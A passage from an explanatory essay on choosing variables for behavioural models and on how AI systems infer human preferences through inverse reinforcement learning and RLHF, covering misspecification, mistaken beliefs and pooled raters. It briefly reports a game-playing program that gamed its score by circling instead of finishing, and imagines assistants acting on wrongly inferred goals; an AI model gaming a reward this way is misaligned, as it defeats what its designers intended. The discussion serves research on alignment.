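A prediction error means little until we know how small it could have been. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be strikingly good for predicting whether a share price will rise, and very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. They propose a measure called *completeness*:

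completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing the average for everyone. The best achievable error is the irreducible error described earlier, which remains even with the best rule that uses the model's variables. If the naive error is 100, the model's error is 40 and the best achievable error is 20, the model has removed 60 of a possible 80 points of error, so its completeness is 75%.

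Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table to estimate the lowest achievable error. When many people have answered the same question, the table predicts their average answer, and no rule based only on the question can have a lower squared error. The researchers tried this on 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who each said what 50 lotteries were worth to them.

| | Squared error | Completeness |
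|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of the lottery (naive rule) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory is nearly complete, but about 65% of the naive error remains because students disagree about what the same lottery is worth. No formula based only on prizes and probabilities can predict that disagreement, so a better formula would gain very little. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest adding facts about the students, such as their answers to other lotteries or how quickly they responded. In another test, people made up sequences of coin tosses that were supposed to look random, and the best theory of how they did it was only 24% complete. A better theory could improve those predictions a lot without any new variables.

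A modeller can therefore use completeness to decide when to look for new variables, but it is always relative to the variables already measured. In the invented city, every commuter faces the same journey, and half of them have a child to drop off. Suppose the planner refits her model there without asking about children, and it correctly predicts a 35.4% chance of taking the bus for everyone. Its error is the average squared difference between the prediction and what each person does, counting the bus as 1 and the car as 0. Guessing 50% for everyone gives an error of 0.25. The refitted model's error is 0.229, and no rule based on times and fares can do better, so the model is 100% complete.

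Now the planner asks about children. The best achievable error falls to 0.169, and the completeness of the same model falls to

(0.25 − 0.229) / (0.25 − 0.169) = 26%

although neither the model nor the commuters have changed. On campus, where no student has a child, the question would have made no difference and the model would still be 100% complete.

The score also depends on the situations in the data. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory of how people play unfamiliar games. It was about two-thirds complete on one large set of games, but 97% complete on games where one move was much better than the others against an opponent who moves at random.

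### How much a theory rules out

Prospect theory might be 95% complete because it describes people correctly, or because its four parameters allow it to fit almost anything. *Restrictiveness* measures how much a theory rules out. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) measures it by fitting the theory to many sets of randomly generated answers. Restrictiveness is the theory's average error on these answers divided by the average error of a crude baseline. If the theory's average error is 14 and the baseline's is 50, the score is 0.28. A score of 0 means that the theory can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than the baseline.

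Liang reports that prospect theory scores 0.28 on lotteries with two outcomes, like those in Zurich. Its success there is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than the 95% figure makes it seem. The theory rules out more when lotteries have more outcomes, so a good fit to those would be more convincing.

In *Theory as data compression* (2026), the made-up answers come from an "eligible set" that the researcher defines in advance. If this set includes absurd answers, such as valuing a lottery less when its prizes go up, a theory can look restrictive merely because it rules out answers nobody would give.

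Adding a free parameter raises completeness and lowers restrictiveness, and Liang suggests weighing the gain against the loss. A planner could give each of 200 neighbourhoods its own constant and match the number of bus passengers in all of them, but the model would have matched any other set of numbers just as well. A single variable for children improves the fit only if bus use differs between neighbourhoods with many parents and those with few.

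Completeness also scores a theory at its best-fitting parameter values, which a planner who borrows a model may not have the data to find. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that uses all the predictions a theory makes, each weighted by its probability under the theory. This version gives a lower score to a theory that allows many badly fitting parameter values.

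### Using machine learning to find variables

When a flexible predictor does much better than a theory, researchers can try to find out which patterns the theory misses. Liang describes a study by Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita of people playing the same game repeatedly. The standard model of how players learn was only about 30% complete. The researchers checked which inputs mattered most to their machine-learning models and found that players were sorting the available moves into two classes. A player's next move depended on whether they had recently chosen one from the same class. Once they added a variable for this, the standard model predicted as well as the best machine-learning method.

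Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict from photographs of people awaiting trial whether a judge would detain them. They generated pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the predicted chance of detention, and asked people to describe the difference. Two of the answers were "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and judges were more likely to release defendants who fitted these descriptions.

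In both studies, the new variable was already hidden in the data, either in the record of earlier moves or in the pixels of a photograph. A planner who applied these methods to the student survey could not discover that children matter, because the survey contains no information about them.

### Keeping the list short

Modellers prefer simple models, a preference called *parsimony*, partly to guard against overfitting. Two common formulas for comparing models, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), include a penalty for each parameter. Both measure fit by the log-likelihood, as Fox's transfer index does. An extra parameter improves a model's AIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. To improve the BIC, it must raise the log-likelihood by more than half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 3.5 for a survey of 1,000 people.

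In the earlier example, the student survey included only one parent, who drove. The model without the variable for children gives her a 17% chance of driving, so fitting her choice perfectly raises the log-likelihood by −ln(0.168) = 1.78. If the survey covers 1,000 students, AIC would keep the variable and BIC would drop it. Neither choice would help the planner much. Dropping the variable leaves the planner knowing nothing about half of the city, and keeping it makes the best-fitting penalty for having a child infinite, because the only parent in the survey drove.

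Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), argue that parsimony is useful for some purposes and harmful for others. They distinguish having few components, such as variables or causes, from being able to fit only a few patterns. Adding a variable to an ordinary regression increases both the number of components and the range of patterns it can fit, but the two don't always increase together. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, and a formula with a single parameter can trace the outline of an elephant. A modeller who counts variables may therefore misjudge how flexible a model is.

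One reason to prefer a short list of variables is that people find it easier to use a model with few components. For example, simple decision trees have helped doctors prioritise victims at the scene of an accident. Another reason is that there is little evidence that complex models predict criminal reoffending, or how the lives of disadvantaged families turn out, any better than models that use a few important variables.

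Parsimony can mislead because every simplification is an assumption. If most new drugs do nothing, it is sensible to assume that an untested drug has no effect. But assuming that aspirin has no side effects would be a mistake, because we already know that it acts on the body in several ways. Dubova and colleagues add that psychologists' models often leave out details of the population, time and place, which can be key variables.

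Complexity also harms predictions less than statisticians once thought. In some cases, prediction error falls as a modeller adds parameters, rises as the model starts to overfit, and falls again when the parameters far outnumber the data points. This pattern is known as *double descent*, and the usual advice covers only the first fall and the rise. In one illustration, the data come from a cubic curve. A cubic model predicts well, a polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, and a polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts well again. This can happen because the fitting method tends to choose a smooth curve from the many that pass through the points.

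Double descent weakens the argument for keeping the number of parameters small, but the examples of it test models on new data of the same kind as the data they were fitted to. Dubova and colleagues say that how well such models work in entirely new settings is still an open question. In the comparison of lotteries in the last section, flexible methods did worst when the lotteries changed. Having few parameters is not enough either, since the planner's student model had very few and was 48 percentage points out.

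### What causes what

Dubova and colleagues also describe an analysis of the price of LEGO sets. Sets for older children appear to cost more than, less than, or the same as sets for younger children, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. All of these results can be correct. Sets for older children may cost more because they contain more pieces, but still cost less than sets for younger children with the same number of pieces. To choose between the models, we have to know which comparison we want to make.

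A planner who wants to know what a faster bus would do needs to estimate the effect of a change. A common way to choose variables is *stepwise selection*, in which a program adds and removes them one at a time according to how much each improves the model's fit. UC Davis' *Variable Selection for Causal Inference*, a set of course notes, advises against using it to estimate such effects.

One danger is that the program will drop a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. In the earlier example, where families lived further out and had longer bus rides, having a child to drop off was a confounder. The program may remove this variable if it predicts bus use only weakly in the survey.

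The program may also include a *mediator*, a variable through which the cause has its effect. If a faster bus persuades some people to sell their cars, car ownership is a mediator. It predicts bus use very well, but a model that holds it fixed leaves out everyone who would sell a car because of the faster bus. McFadden's BART model included the number of cars in each household, which is reasonable for forecasting the first few months, when people still have the same cars, but less so for forecasting the next 20 years.

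A *collider* is a variable that both the cause and the outcome affect. Suppose people complain to the bus company either because their bus is slow or because they ride often enough to notice other faults. A complainer with a fast bus is then probably a frequent rider. Among complainers, faster buses will appear to make people ride more often, even if speed has no effect on how often anyone rides.

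### Woodward's criteria

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed criteria for choosing variables to explain what causes what. Among other things, it should be clear what changing a variable would involve and what would follow. It should also be possible to change each variable while the others stay fixed, and the relationships between the variables should continue to hold when circumstances change.

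Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* uses total cholesterol to illustrate why interventions need to be well defined. In a hypothetical trial, patients on a diet that keeps their total cholesterol at a medium level are 20% less likely to develop heart disease than patients whose cholesterol stays high. We cannot infer the effect of lowering total cholesterol from this result, because the total consists mainly of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A different diet could produce the same total with more LDL and less HDL, and have a very different effect on the heart.

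Total travel time has the same defect if people dislike waiting more than riding. Suppose a minute of waiting lowers the value of the bus by 0.08 and a minute of riding lowers it by 0.04. Saving ten minutes then raises the value by 0.8 if the company runs more buses, which cuts waiting, and by 0.4 if it builds a bus lane, which cuts riding. A model that includes only total time will predict the same result for both.

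Well-defined interventions do not always single out one set of variables. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) builds on a proof that two sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. For example, the planner could replace bus time and car time with their sum and difference without losing information. But a bus lane that does not affect car time changes only one variable in the original pair but both in the new one, so the original pair is more convenient for her. Eberhardt examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can settle such choices.

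Greene (2020) argues in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences* that Woodward's criteria are hard to apply in the social sciences, where many concepts are vague or contested. A planner might want a variable for how "convenient" a bus is, but people mean different things by the word, and nobody can change convenience without changing something more specific.

Statistical methods for finding causes can't make these choices for the modeller, because they start from a list of variables. Dong notes that the standard framework for causal modelling assumes a suitable list and has no procedure for checking it. A program that searches a table of data for causal relationships can test how the columns are related, but it can't detect that a column labelled "cholesterol" should be two columns, or that a column for children is missing.

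### Relationships that change with the policy

Stability is especially hard to achieve when people adjust to the policy the model is supposed to evaluate. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted under one policy can fail under another, because people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. In past data, for instance, high inflation often went with low unemployment. If a government tried to exploit this by keeping inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment would no longer be low.

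A bus company could make the same mistake. Suppose commuters decide whether to keep a car by looking at the average fare they expect over the coming year, and each dollar off that average raises the bus's share by 8 percentage points. So far, the company has offered only three-month discounts. A discount of $1 therefore lowers the expected average by 25 cents, and the planner observes a gain of

0.25 × 8 = 2 points

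She concludes that a permanent cut of $1 would also raise the share by 2 points. But a permanent cut lowers the expected average by the full dollar, so the true gain is 8 points.

The planner's figure of 2 combines a fact about commuters with a fact about the company's old policy. She could avoid the error by modelling the expected fare instead of today's fare, but no test of predictive gain would have led her to do so. In her data, a discount always lowers the expected fare by a quarter of the discount, so the two variables predict equally well. She needs a theory of how commuters decide to justify preferring the expected fare.

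Even a model based on expectations may not be stable. The figure of 8 points could change as people grow richer, just as the cost parameters did in Fox's tests. Expectations are also much harder to record than fares. Lucas's argument is a strong reason to distrust predictions about a new policy from a model that merely fits data from the old one, but it doesn't guarantee that a model with more theory will do better.

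### What the model is for

A variable can be essential for one decision and irrelevant to another. Suppose the city has 10,000 commuters, and the company can either cut the fare by $1 or open a nursery next to the main bus stop. With the numbers used earlier, the fare cut would attract about 340 more passengers. If the nursery halved the penalty for having a child, from 2.5 to 1.25, the share of parents who take the bus would rise from 10.9% to 29.9%, adding about 950 passengers. The company can't compare these options using a model that leaves out children, even if the model forecasts the current number of passengers perfectly.

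The planner's purpose also affects how she should measure errors. Suppose commuters with free parking at work have a 60% chance of taking the bus and the others have an 80% chance. If she counts how many individual choices she guesses correctly, knowing who has free parking doesn't help, because she should guess "bus" for everybody. But parking matters a lot if she has to decide how many seats to provide, because a district where everyone has free parking needs a quarter fewer seats than one where nobody does.

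Some errors also cost more than others. If leaving a passenger at the stop costs the company four times as much as running an empty seat, the company should provide enough seats for everybody on 80% of days. The planner then needs to know both the average demand and how much it varies from day to day. Variables such as rain and exam weeks may therefore be worth including even if they hardly affect the annual total.

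### Attitudes to risk among German pupils

A study of German schoolchildren shows how leaving out a variable can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a whole subject. Many researchers have used lotteries to measure people's attitudes to risk and looked for a connection with smoking, saving and other everyday behaviour, but the results have often been weak or inconsistent. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suspected that this was partly because most of these researchers had measured only *risk aversion*, the tendency to prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff.

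Economic theory describes other attitudes to risk as well. A person is *prudent* if, when they have to face a risk, they would rather face it when they are well off than when they are badly off. One of the study's tasks offered two lotteries, each with four equally likely payoffs:

A: 30, 70, 100 or 100

B: 50, 50, 80 or 120

Lotteries A and B both start with an equal chance of 50 or 100. Lottery A adds a gamble of plus or minus 20 to the bad outcome, and lottery B adds it to the good one, so a prudent person chooses B. Both lotteries have an average of 75 and a variance of 825, so a model that describes a lottery only by these two numbers can't explain why anyone would prefer one to the other.

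*Temperance* is a preference for spreading risks out. A temperate person who must face two unrelated gambles would rather face one in the good outcome and the other in the bad outcome than both in the same outcome.

Schneider and Sutter tested 658 pupils at four schools, nearly all aged 10 to 18. Each pupil made 18 choices between a guaranteed payment and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. The researchers used these choices to estimate a curve showing how much each pupil valued different amounts of money. They calculated risk aversion, prudence and temperance from the curve's second, third and fourth derivatives. They also asked the pupils about their health, money, planning and phone use.

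The table gives some of the results. Each number is the change in a behaviour, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in the attitude. The first column of numbers uses a simple measure of risk aversion, as most earlier studies did. The other columns come from a model that includes all three attitudes.

| | Risk aversion alone | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance |
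|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy behaviour | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Smartphone addiction | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Risky investment | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Short-term prevention | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Cautious planning | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

More prudent pupils reported clearly less unhealthy behaviour and less phone addiction. A researcher who looked only at the first column would miss this and conclude that attitudes to risk have nothing to do with either.

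Short-term prevention means things like packing food for a long journey. More risk-averse pupils did more of it and more prudent pupils did less, as one theory predicts, because prudent people prefer to save their resources for whatever may go wrong. Risk-averse pupils also tended to be prudent, with a correlation of 0.56, so when the model includes only risk aversion, the two effects nearly cancel and risk aversion appears unrelated to short-term prevention.

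The study also helps to explain why asking people how willing they are to take risks in general often predicts their behaviour better than lotteries do. Among these pupils, the survey question was related to six of the 11 behaviours, compared with four for the simple measure of risk aversion. But the answers reflected prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion, and once the researchers accounted for those two, the question no longer predicted health-related behaviour. Because the question combines several traits, as total cholesterol combines several types, it may be good enough for predicting which pupils will smoke but not for explaining why.

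The effects are modest. A coefficient of 0.16 corresponds to less than 3% of the variation in phone addiction between pupils. The pupils reported their own behaviour, and the study can't show that prudence caused it. Risk aversion may still matter for health, because its estimate in the full model is so imprecise that an effect as large as prudence's would be consistent with the data. The result for prudence is more secure, because it also appeared when the researchers simply counted each pupil's prudent choices in three tasks like the one above.

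An earlier study of Dutch adults also linked prudence and temperance to financial decisions, so that link is not limited to German teenagers. Schneider and Sutter knew of no earlier study that had tested the link with health, so nobody yet knows whether it holds for adults.

### When the rules disagree

What a commuter did yesterday is probably the best single predictor of what they will do today. A model with this variable could be very accurate with only one or two parameters, so it would do well on predictive gain and parsimony. But it would be almost useless for deciding whether to cut the fare, because it contains nothing that the company can change.

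A planner who intends to change something should therefore start with the decision and include every variable that her options would alter. If she also intends to use the model on people unlike those she surveyed, she should add any variable that is likely to affect their behaviour and likely to be more or less common among them. She can then test the model's predictions to see whether it uses these variables well. Keeping the model simple is a good reason to remove a variable only if the survey showed no effect despite including enough people whom the variable could affect.

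The planner still has to judge which differences between students and other people are likely to matter, and she can't learn this from her data. Schneider and Sutter measured prudence because economists had been arguing since 1968 that it should affect saving. The interviewers in the school-grades study learned about the basement and the video games by talking to Charles's family. The planner could learn about the nursery run by asking a few dozen drivers why they don't take the bus.

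## What happens when an AI infers what people want from a wrong model of how they act?

The planner's models only have to forecast what people will do. An AI system that acts on people's behalf also needs a goal, which its designers often find hard to write down. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program that played a boat-racing game. It never finished the course because a bug let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

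In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes people's behaviour and infers a *reward function*, a numerical description of what they want, so the designers do not write the goal themselves. The planner did something similar when she divided the students' time parameter by their cost parameter and concluded that an hour was worth $6 to them.

To infer what people want from what they do, the program needs a behavioural model that connects the two. Most researchers assume that people choose well apart from random noise, so that the better an option is for someone, the more likely they are to take it. This model, known in the field as *Boltzmann rationality*, is the logit model again, except that the value of an option now includes everything it leads to later.

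Skalse and Abate point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a wrong reward function need not matter if the aim is only to imitate someone, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what the person wants.

### Nine days to write a paper

Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper, and writing it takes one tedious day. She waits eight days and writes it on the ninth. A program tries to infer from her behaviour whether she cares about the paper.

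The program starts with even odds. It assumes that Alice picks the better option 95% of the time, and that she is equally likely to pick either when two options are practically as good. If she doesn't care, waiting is better every day, and the probability of six days of waiting is 0.95^6, or 74%. If she does care, writing today is about as good as writing tomorrow, so she should write on any given day with a probability of one half. The probability of six days of waiting is then 0.5^6, or 1.6%. After six days, the probability that she cares has fallen to

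0.016 / (0.016 + 0.735) = 2%

When she writes the paper on the ninth day, this figure rises only to 10%, because under this model somebody who doesn't care is still more likely to write it once by mistake than somebody who cares is to wait eight days.

The model leaves out procrastination. Many people feel today's effort in full but give less weight to everything that comes later. Suppose Alice counts everything after today at half its value, and that the paper, which pays off after the deadline, is worth five days of tedious work to her. On each of the first eight days she compares

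writing today: −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5

writing tomorrow: 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2

She keeps putting the paper off because writing it tomorrow always looks better. On the ninth day she has to choose between 1.5 and nothing, so she writes it.

Suppose a second program also starts with even odds that Alice cares, but assumes that half the people who care procrastinate this way.

| Probability that Alice cares | Model without procrastination | Model with procrastination |
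|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After six days of waiting | 2% | 34% |
| After she writes the paper on day nine | 10% | 91% |

While Alice waits, the second program cannot distinguish procrastination from not caring about the paper, because both lead to the same behaviour until the last day. The first program concludes that she doesn't care, and an assistant that relied on it might have cleared the paper from her calendar on day seven.

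Armstrong and Mindermann credit Owain Evans and colleagues with showing, in 2015, that a program built on the assumption that people's errors are random can wrongly infer a preference from a repeated error. Evans and colleagues also built programs that estimate a person's biases, such as procrastination, together with their preferences.

### When the better predictor is wrong about the goal

A program with the wrong model of a person can still predict her behaviour accurately, so its designers may not notice the error. Suppose a student spends 99 days on dull exercises in order to pass an exam on day 100. A program that models her as enjoying dull exercises predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. Another program models her as wanting to pass the exam, but is slightly wrong about how she plans her time and mispredicts two days. If the designers choose by accuracy, they will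 choose the first program, even though it is wrong about what she wants.

The mistake becomes apparent if the student can take the exam early. The first program predicts that she will keep doing the exercises, and an assistant built on it would keep finding her new ones.

Steinhardt suggests a stricter test. An inferred preference should give good predictions in a wide variety of circumstances, including ones that have not happened, not just those like the data. This test would catch the error about the student. It is hard to carry out, as he admits, because nobody has records of things that have not happened.

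Even this test would not settle every case. A smoker in denial about the risks might go on smoking in any circumstances, even if there were a perfect treatment for addiction. One theory is that he values smoking. Another is that he does not value it and smokes because he is addicted. Both predict that he will smoke whatever happens, but an assistant should offer him cigarettes only if the first is true.

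### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the smoker's case is typical. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. A commuter who drives every day may like driving and choose well, hate driving and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and drive regardless. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and so does any other reward function when paired with a suitable planner.

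An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever the assistant does, its result under some reward function will fall short of the best possible one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. The assistant can't rule out that reward function by observing behaviour, because every reward function is compatible with the behaviour it sees.

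Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the commuter must reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The explanation that everything she does is exactly what she wants to do adds almost nothing to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. But it implies that she wanted every mistake she makes.

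Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its reverse. If we negate the reward function in the most sensible account of the commuter's wants and biases, and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it is given, the program produces the same behaviour and is only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones because it has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias. The argument also depends on the programming language, because somebody could design one in which the sensible account is a single symbol, although that language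 would have the answer built in.

This ambiguity matters because an assistant acts on the preferences it infers. If it infers that the commuter likes driving, it will help her buy a better car, and if it infers that she hates driving, it will help her sell the car she has. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where it makes no practical difference which of two theories a physicist uses if they always make the same predictions.

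So a program can't learn what people want from their behaviour alone, however much it observes. It also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, about which wants are likely and what reasonable behaviour looks like. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when a friend is acting against her own interests. The planner's problem with the student survey was easier, because she could have solved it by surveying some parents.

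### How much does a small error matter?

Any assumptions that designers make about human behaviour will be slightly wrong, and a small error in the model of people can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging one concerns actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, there could be a person whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This person would have to deviate from the model at exactly the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist.

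The encouraging result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between real and assumed behaviour

If the gap halves, so does the limit. The number c is larger when behaviour depends on the reward function in a more regular way. The result requires, roughly, that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better never leads them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this plausible requirement fails.

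They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. Players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed they were near-perfect pilots put the pad in the wrong place. The program's error shrank gradually as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to the players' real behaviour.

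This is good evidence that small errors need not be disastrous, but the test was easy. Each intermediate model was a mixture of the near-perfect pilot and the real players, so every step brought the model closer to the real players. A modeller who doesn't know the truth could easily improve one part of a model and make another part worse. The program also had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, whereas describing a real person's reward function would take many.

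Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently the functions rank courses of action, from 0 (identical rankings) to 1. They found that if the program is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to, the standard models can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, which is a very large distance. An error about how noisy people's choices are doesn't have this effect.

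A small error about how someone discounts the future can lead to a large error about what she wants. Suppose a woman values a dollar tomorrow at 90 cents today. If a bank offers her $900 now in return for $1,000 tomorrow, she is indifferent. A program that assumes 91 cents calculates that the loan should seem $10 worse than nothing to her, so it infers from her indifference that she gets $10 worth of pleasure from borrowing. If the loan were a thousand times larger, the inferred pleasure would be worth $10,000, which may outweigh everything she actually cares about, even though the program is still wrong about discounting by only one cent. Real errors are likely to be larger than a cent, since the students and the general public in Snowberg and Yariv's survey differed by ten cents in how they valued a dollar a month away.

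Hong and colleagues have a result about discounting that seems to contradict this, since it limits the gap in behaviour to a multiple of the error in the discount factor (the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay). But they assume that rewards have a maximum size, which rules out enormous loans, and that a single reward function fits the data best. The multiple can also be so large that the limit rules out very little. For five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.989, the limit on the gap is 91, while a model that predicts a 50% chance of taking the bus for someone who always takes it has a gap of only 0.7.

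Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error as the numerical difference between reward functions. If one reward function gives tiny values to every option and another gives the same values with the signs reversed, the two are numerically close but rank the options in opposite order.

The two papers differ mostly in how much they assume the designer knows in advance. Skalse and Abate accept that a designer might avoid the worst errors by considering only some reward functions, provided that the true one is among them. If the designer's list of things the woman might want doesn't include borrowing for its own sake, the program can't wrongly infer that she likes it. But with a short list, the program will also miss anything she does want that isn't on it, much as the student model missed the nursery run.

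The kind of mistake people make may matter less than whether the program models it correctly. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming random noise harmed inference far more than the simulated people's biases did when the program modelled them correctly. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a bigger one further away. A program that assumes random noise infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

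Hong and colleagues report that knowing how a person is irrational can even make it easier to infer what they want than if they chose perfectly. A perfect chooser who prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, whether the preference is strong or weak. If someone makes more mistakes when the preference is weak, how often they pick tea indicates how strong it is.

### People with mistaken beliefs

People also make choices that look odd because they are wrong about the facts. Suppose a student believes that the 40-minute bus ride takes an hour. In the student model each minute lowers the value of the bus by 0.04, so her 20-minute error makes her act as if the bus were worth 0.8 less. A program that assumes she knows the timetable will infer that she dislikes buses by that amount. The bus company might then fit softer seats, although a timetable would have corrected her mistake.

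Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether beliefs affect the feedback people give to an AI. They asked 211 people to help plan routes for Elfie, an elf who has to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Everyone had the same goal, but they told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable, and the others that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't find out whether what they had been told was true.

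They then gave feedback in three ways, by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a planned route to correct it, and placing obstacles to stop Elfie and force a new plan. The researchers scored each response by how closely the resulting route resembled one suited to slippery ground.

The instructions shifted this score by about one standard deviation. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of comparisons would not have removed the problem. A program that had been told the ground was stable, and that modelled every participant as knowing this, could have wrongly inferred that half of them liked long walks.

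Shaheen and colleagues also asked participants how likely Elfie was to slip near an edge. Changes in their answers accounted for about 55% of the shift in feedback when the pictures showed dry grass and 33% when they showed ice. The rest may be due to beliefs that a single five-point question didn't capture, or to participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment gives strong evidence that the instructions changed the feedback, and somewhat weaker evidence that they did so by changing beliefs.

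Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and nearly all had links to one university. This matters less here than in the comparison of students with farmers, because the question was whether beliefs can change feedback at all. But the study can't show how large the effect is in ordinary life, where mistaken beliefs are usually subtler than the belief that safe ground is deadly. The researchers measured only the feedback and did not train a program on it. They cite 2020 work by Gong and Zhang that inferred rewards and found that a program that ignores mistaken beliefs can infer the opposite of what people want.

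### When the omitted variable is who is rating

Companies train chat assistants partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the assistant is then trained to give answers with a high reward. The program usually fits the same logit formula that the planner used for buses and cars, with the rewards of the two answers in place of the values of the two journeys. These rewards depend on the question and the answer but not on the rater, so the formula treats all raters as one person whose choices are a little random.

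Suppose 55% of people prefer answer A, and it is better for them by 1 unit. The other 45% prefer answer B, which is better for them by 10 units. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 55% of the comparisons, and the fitted rewards differ by ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 in its favour. The assistant learns to give answer A. But B would be better on average, by

0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 1 = 3.95 units per person

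The fitted reward function describes a person who slightly prefers A, but nearly half of the real people strongly prefer B. Similarly, the adjusted model of the invented city gave everyone a 35% chance of taking the bus, although nobody's actual chance was 35%.

Random errors can make pooled votes more informative about which answer is better on average. If each person instead chooses according to a logit formula with their own values, the 55% who prefer A by 1 unit pick it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 units almost always pick B. A's share falls to 0.55 × 73% = 40%, and the assistant learns to give answer B. But the votes only partly reflect how strong preferences are, because the logit curve is flat at the ends, so people who prefer B by 10 units pick it about as often as people who prefer it by 100. If 70% of people preferred A by 1 unit and 30% preferred B by 10,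 A would win 51% of the votes even though B was still better on average.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define *hidden context* as anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's inputs. They imagine a company that trains an assistant to help school pupils apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, so the assistant learns to mention it less often. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college. Besides the rater's identity, hidden context may include the day of the week, or whether the company told raters to look for helpful answers or for harmless ones.

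Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward function fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up. Under this rule, the answer that most raters rank first can lose. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A gets 55% of the vote against each of the others, so its average is 55%. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 72.5%, and it receives the highest reward. Without C, which everyone likes less than B, A would have come first.

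*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as one of the known faults that RLHF inherits from Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that RLHF also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example, if A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would win.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the results of pooling can get. They define *distortion* as the highest average benefit any system could have achieved, divided by the average benefit the trained system achieves. Their raters make random errors, and β measures how reliably they pick the better answer. With a β of 5, a rater who would get the maximum benefit from one answer and none from the other picks correctly 99.3% of the time.

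If each rater makes only one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the distortion is at least

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

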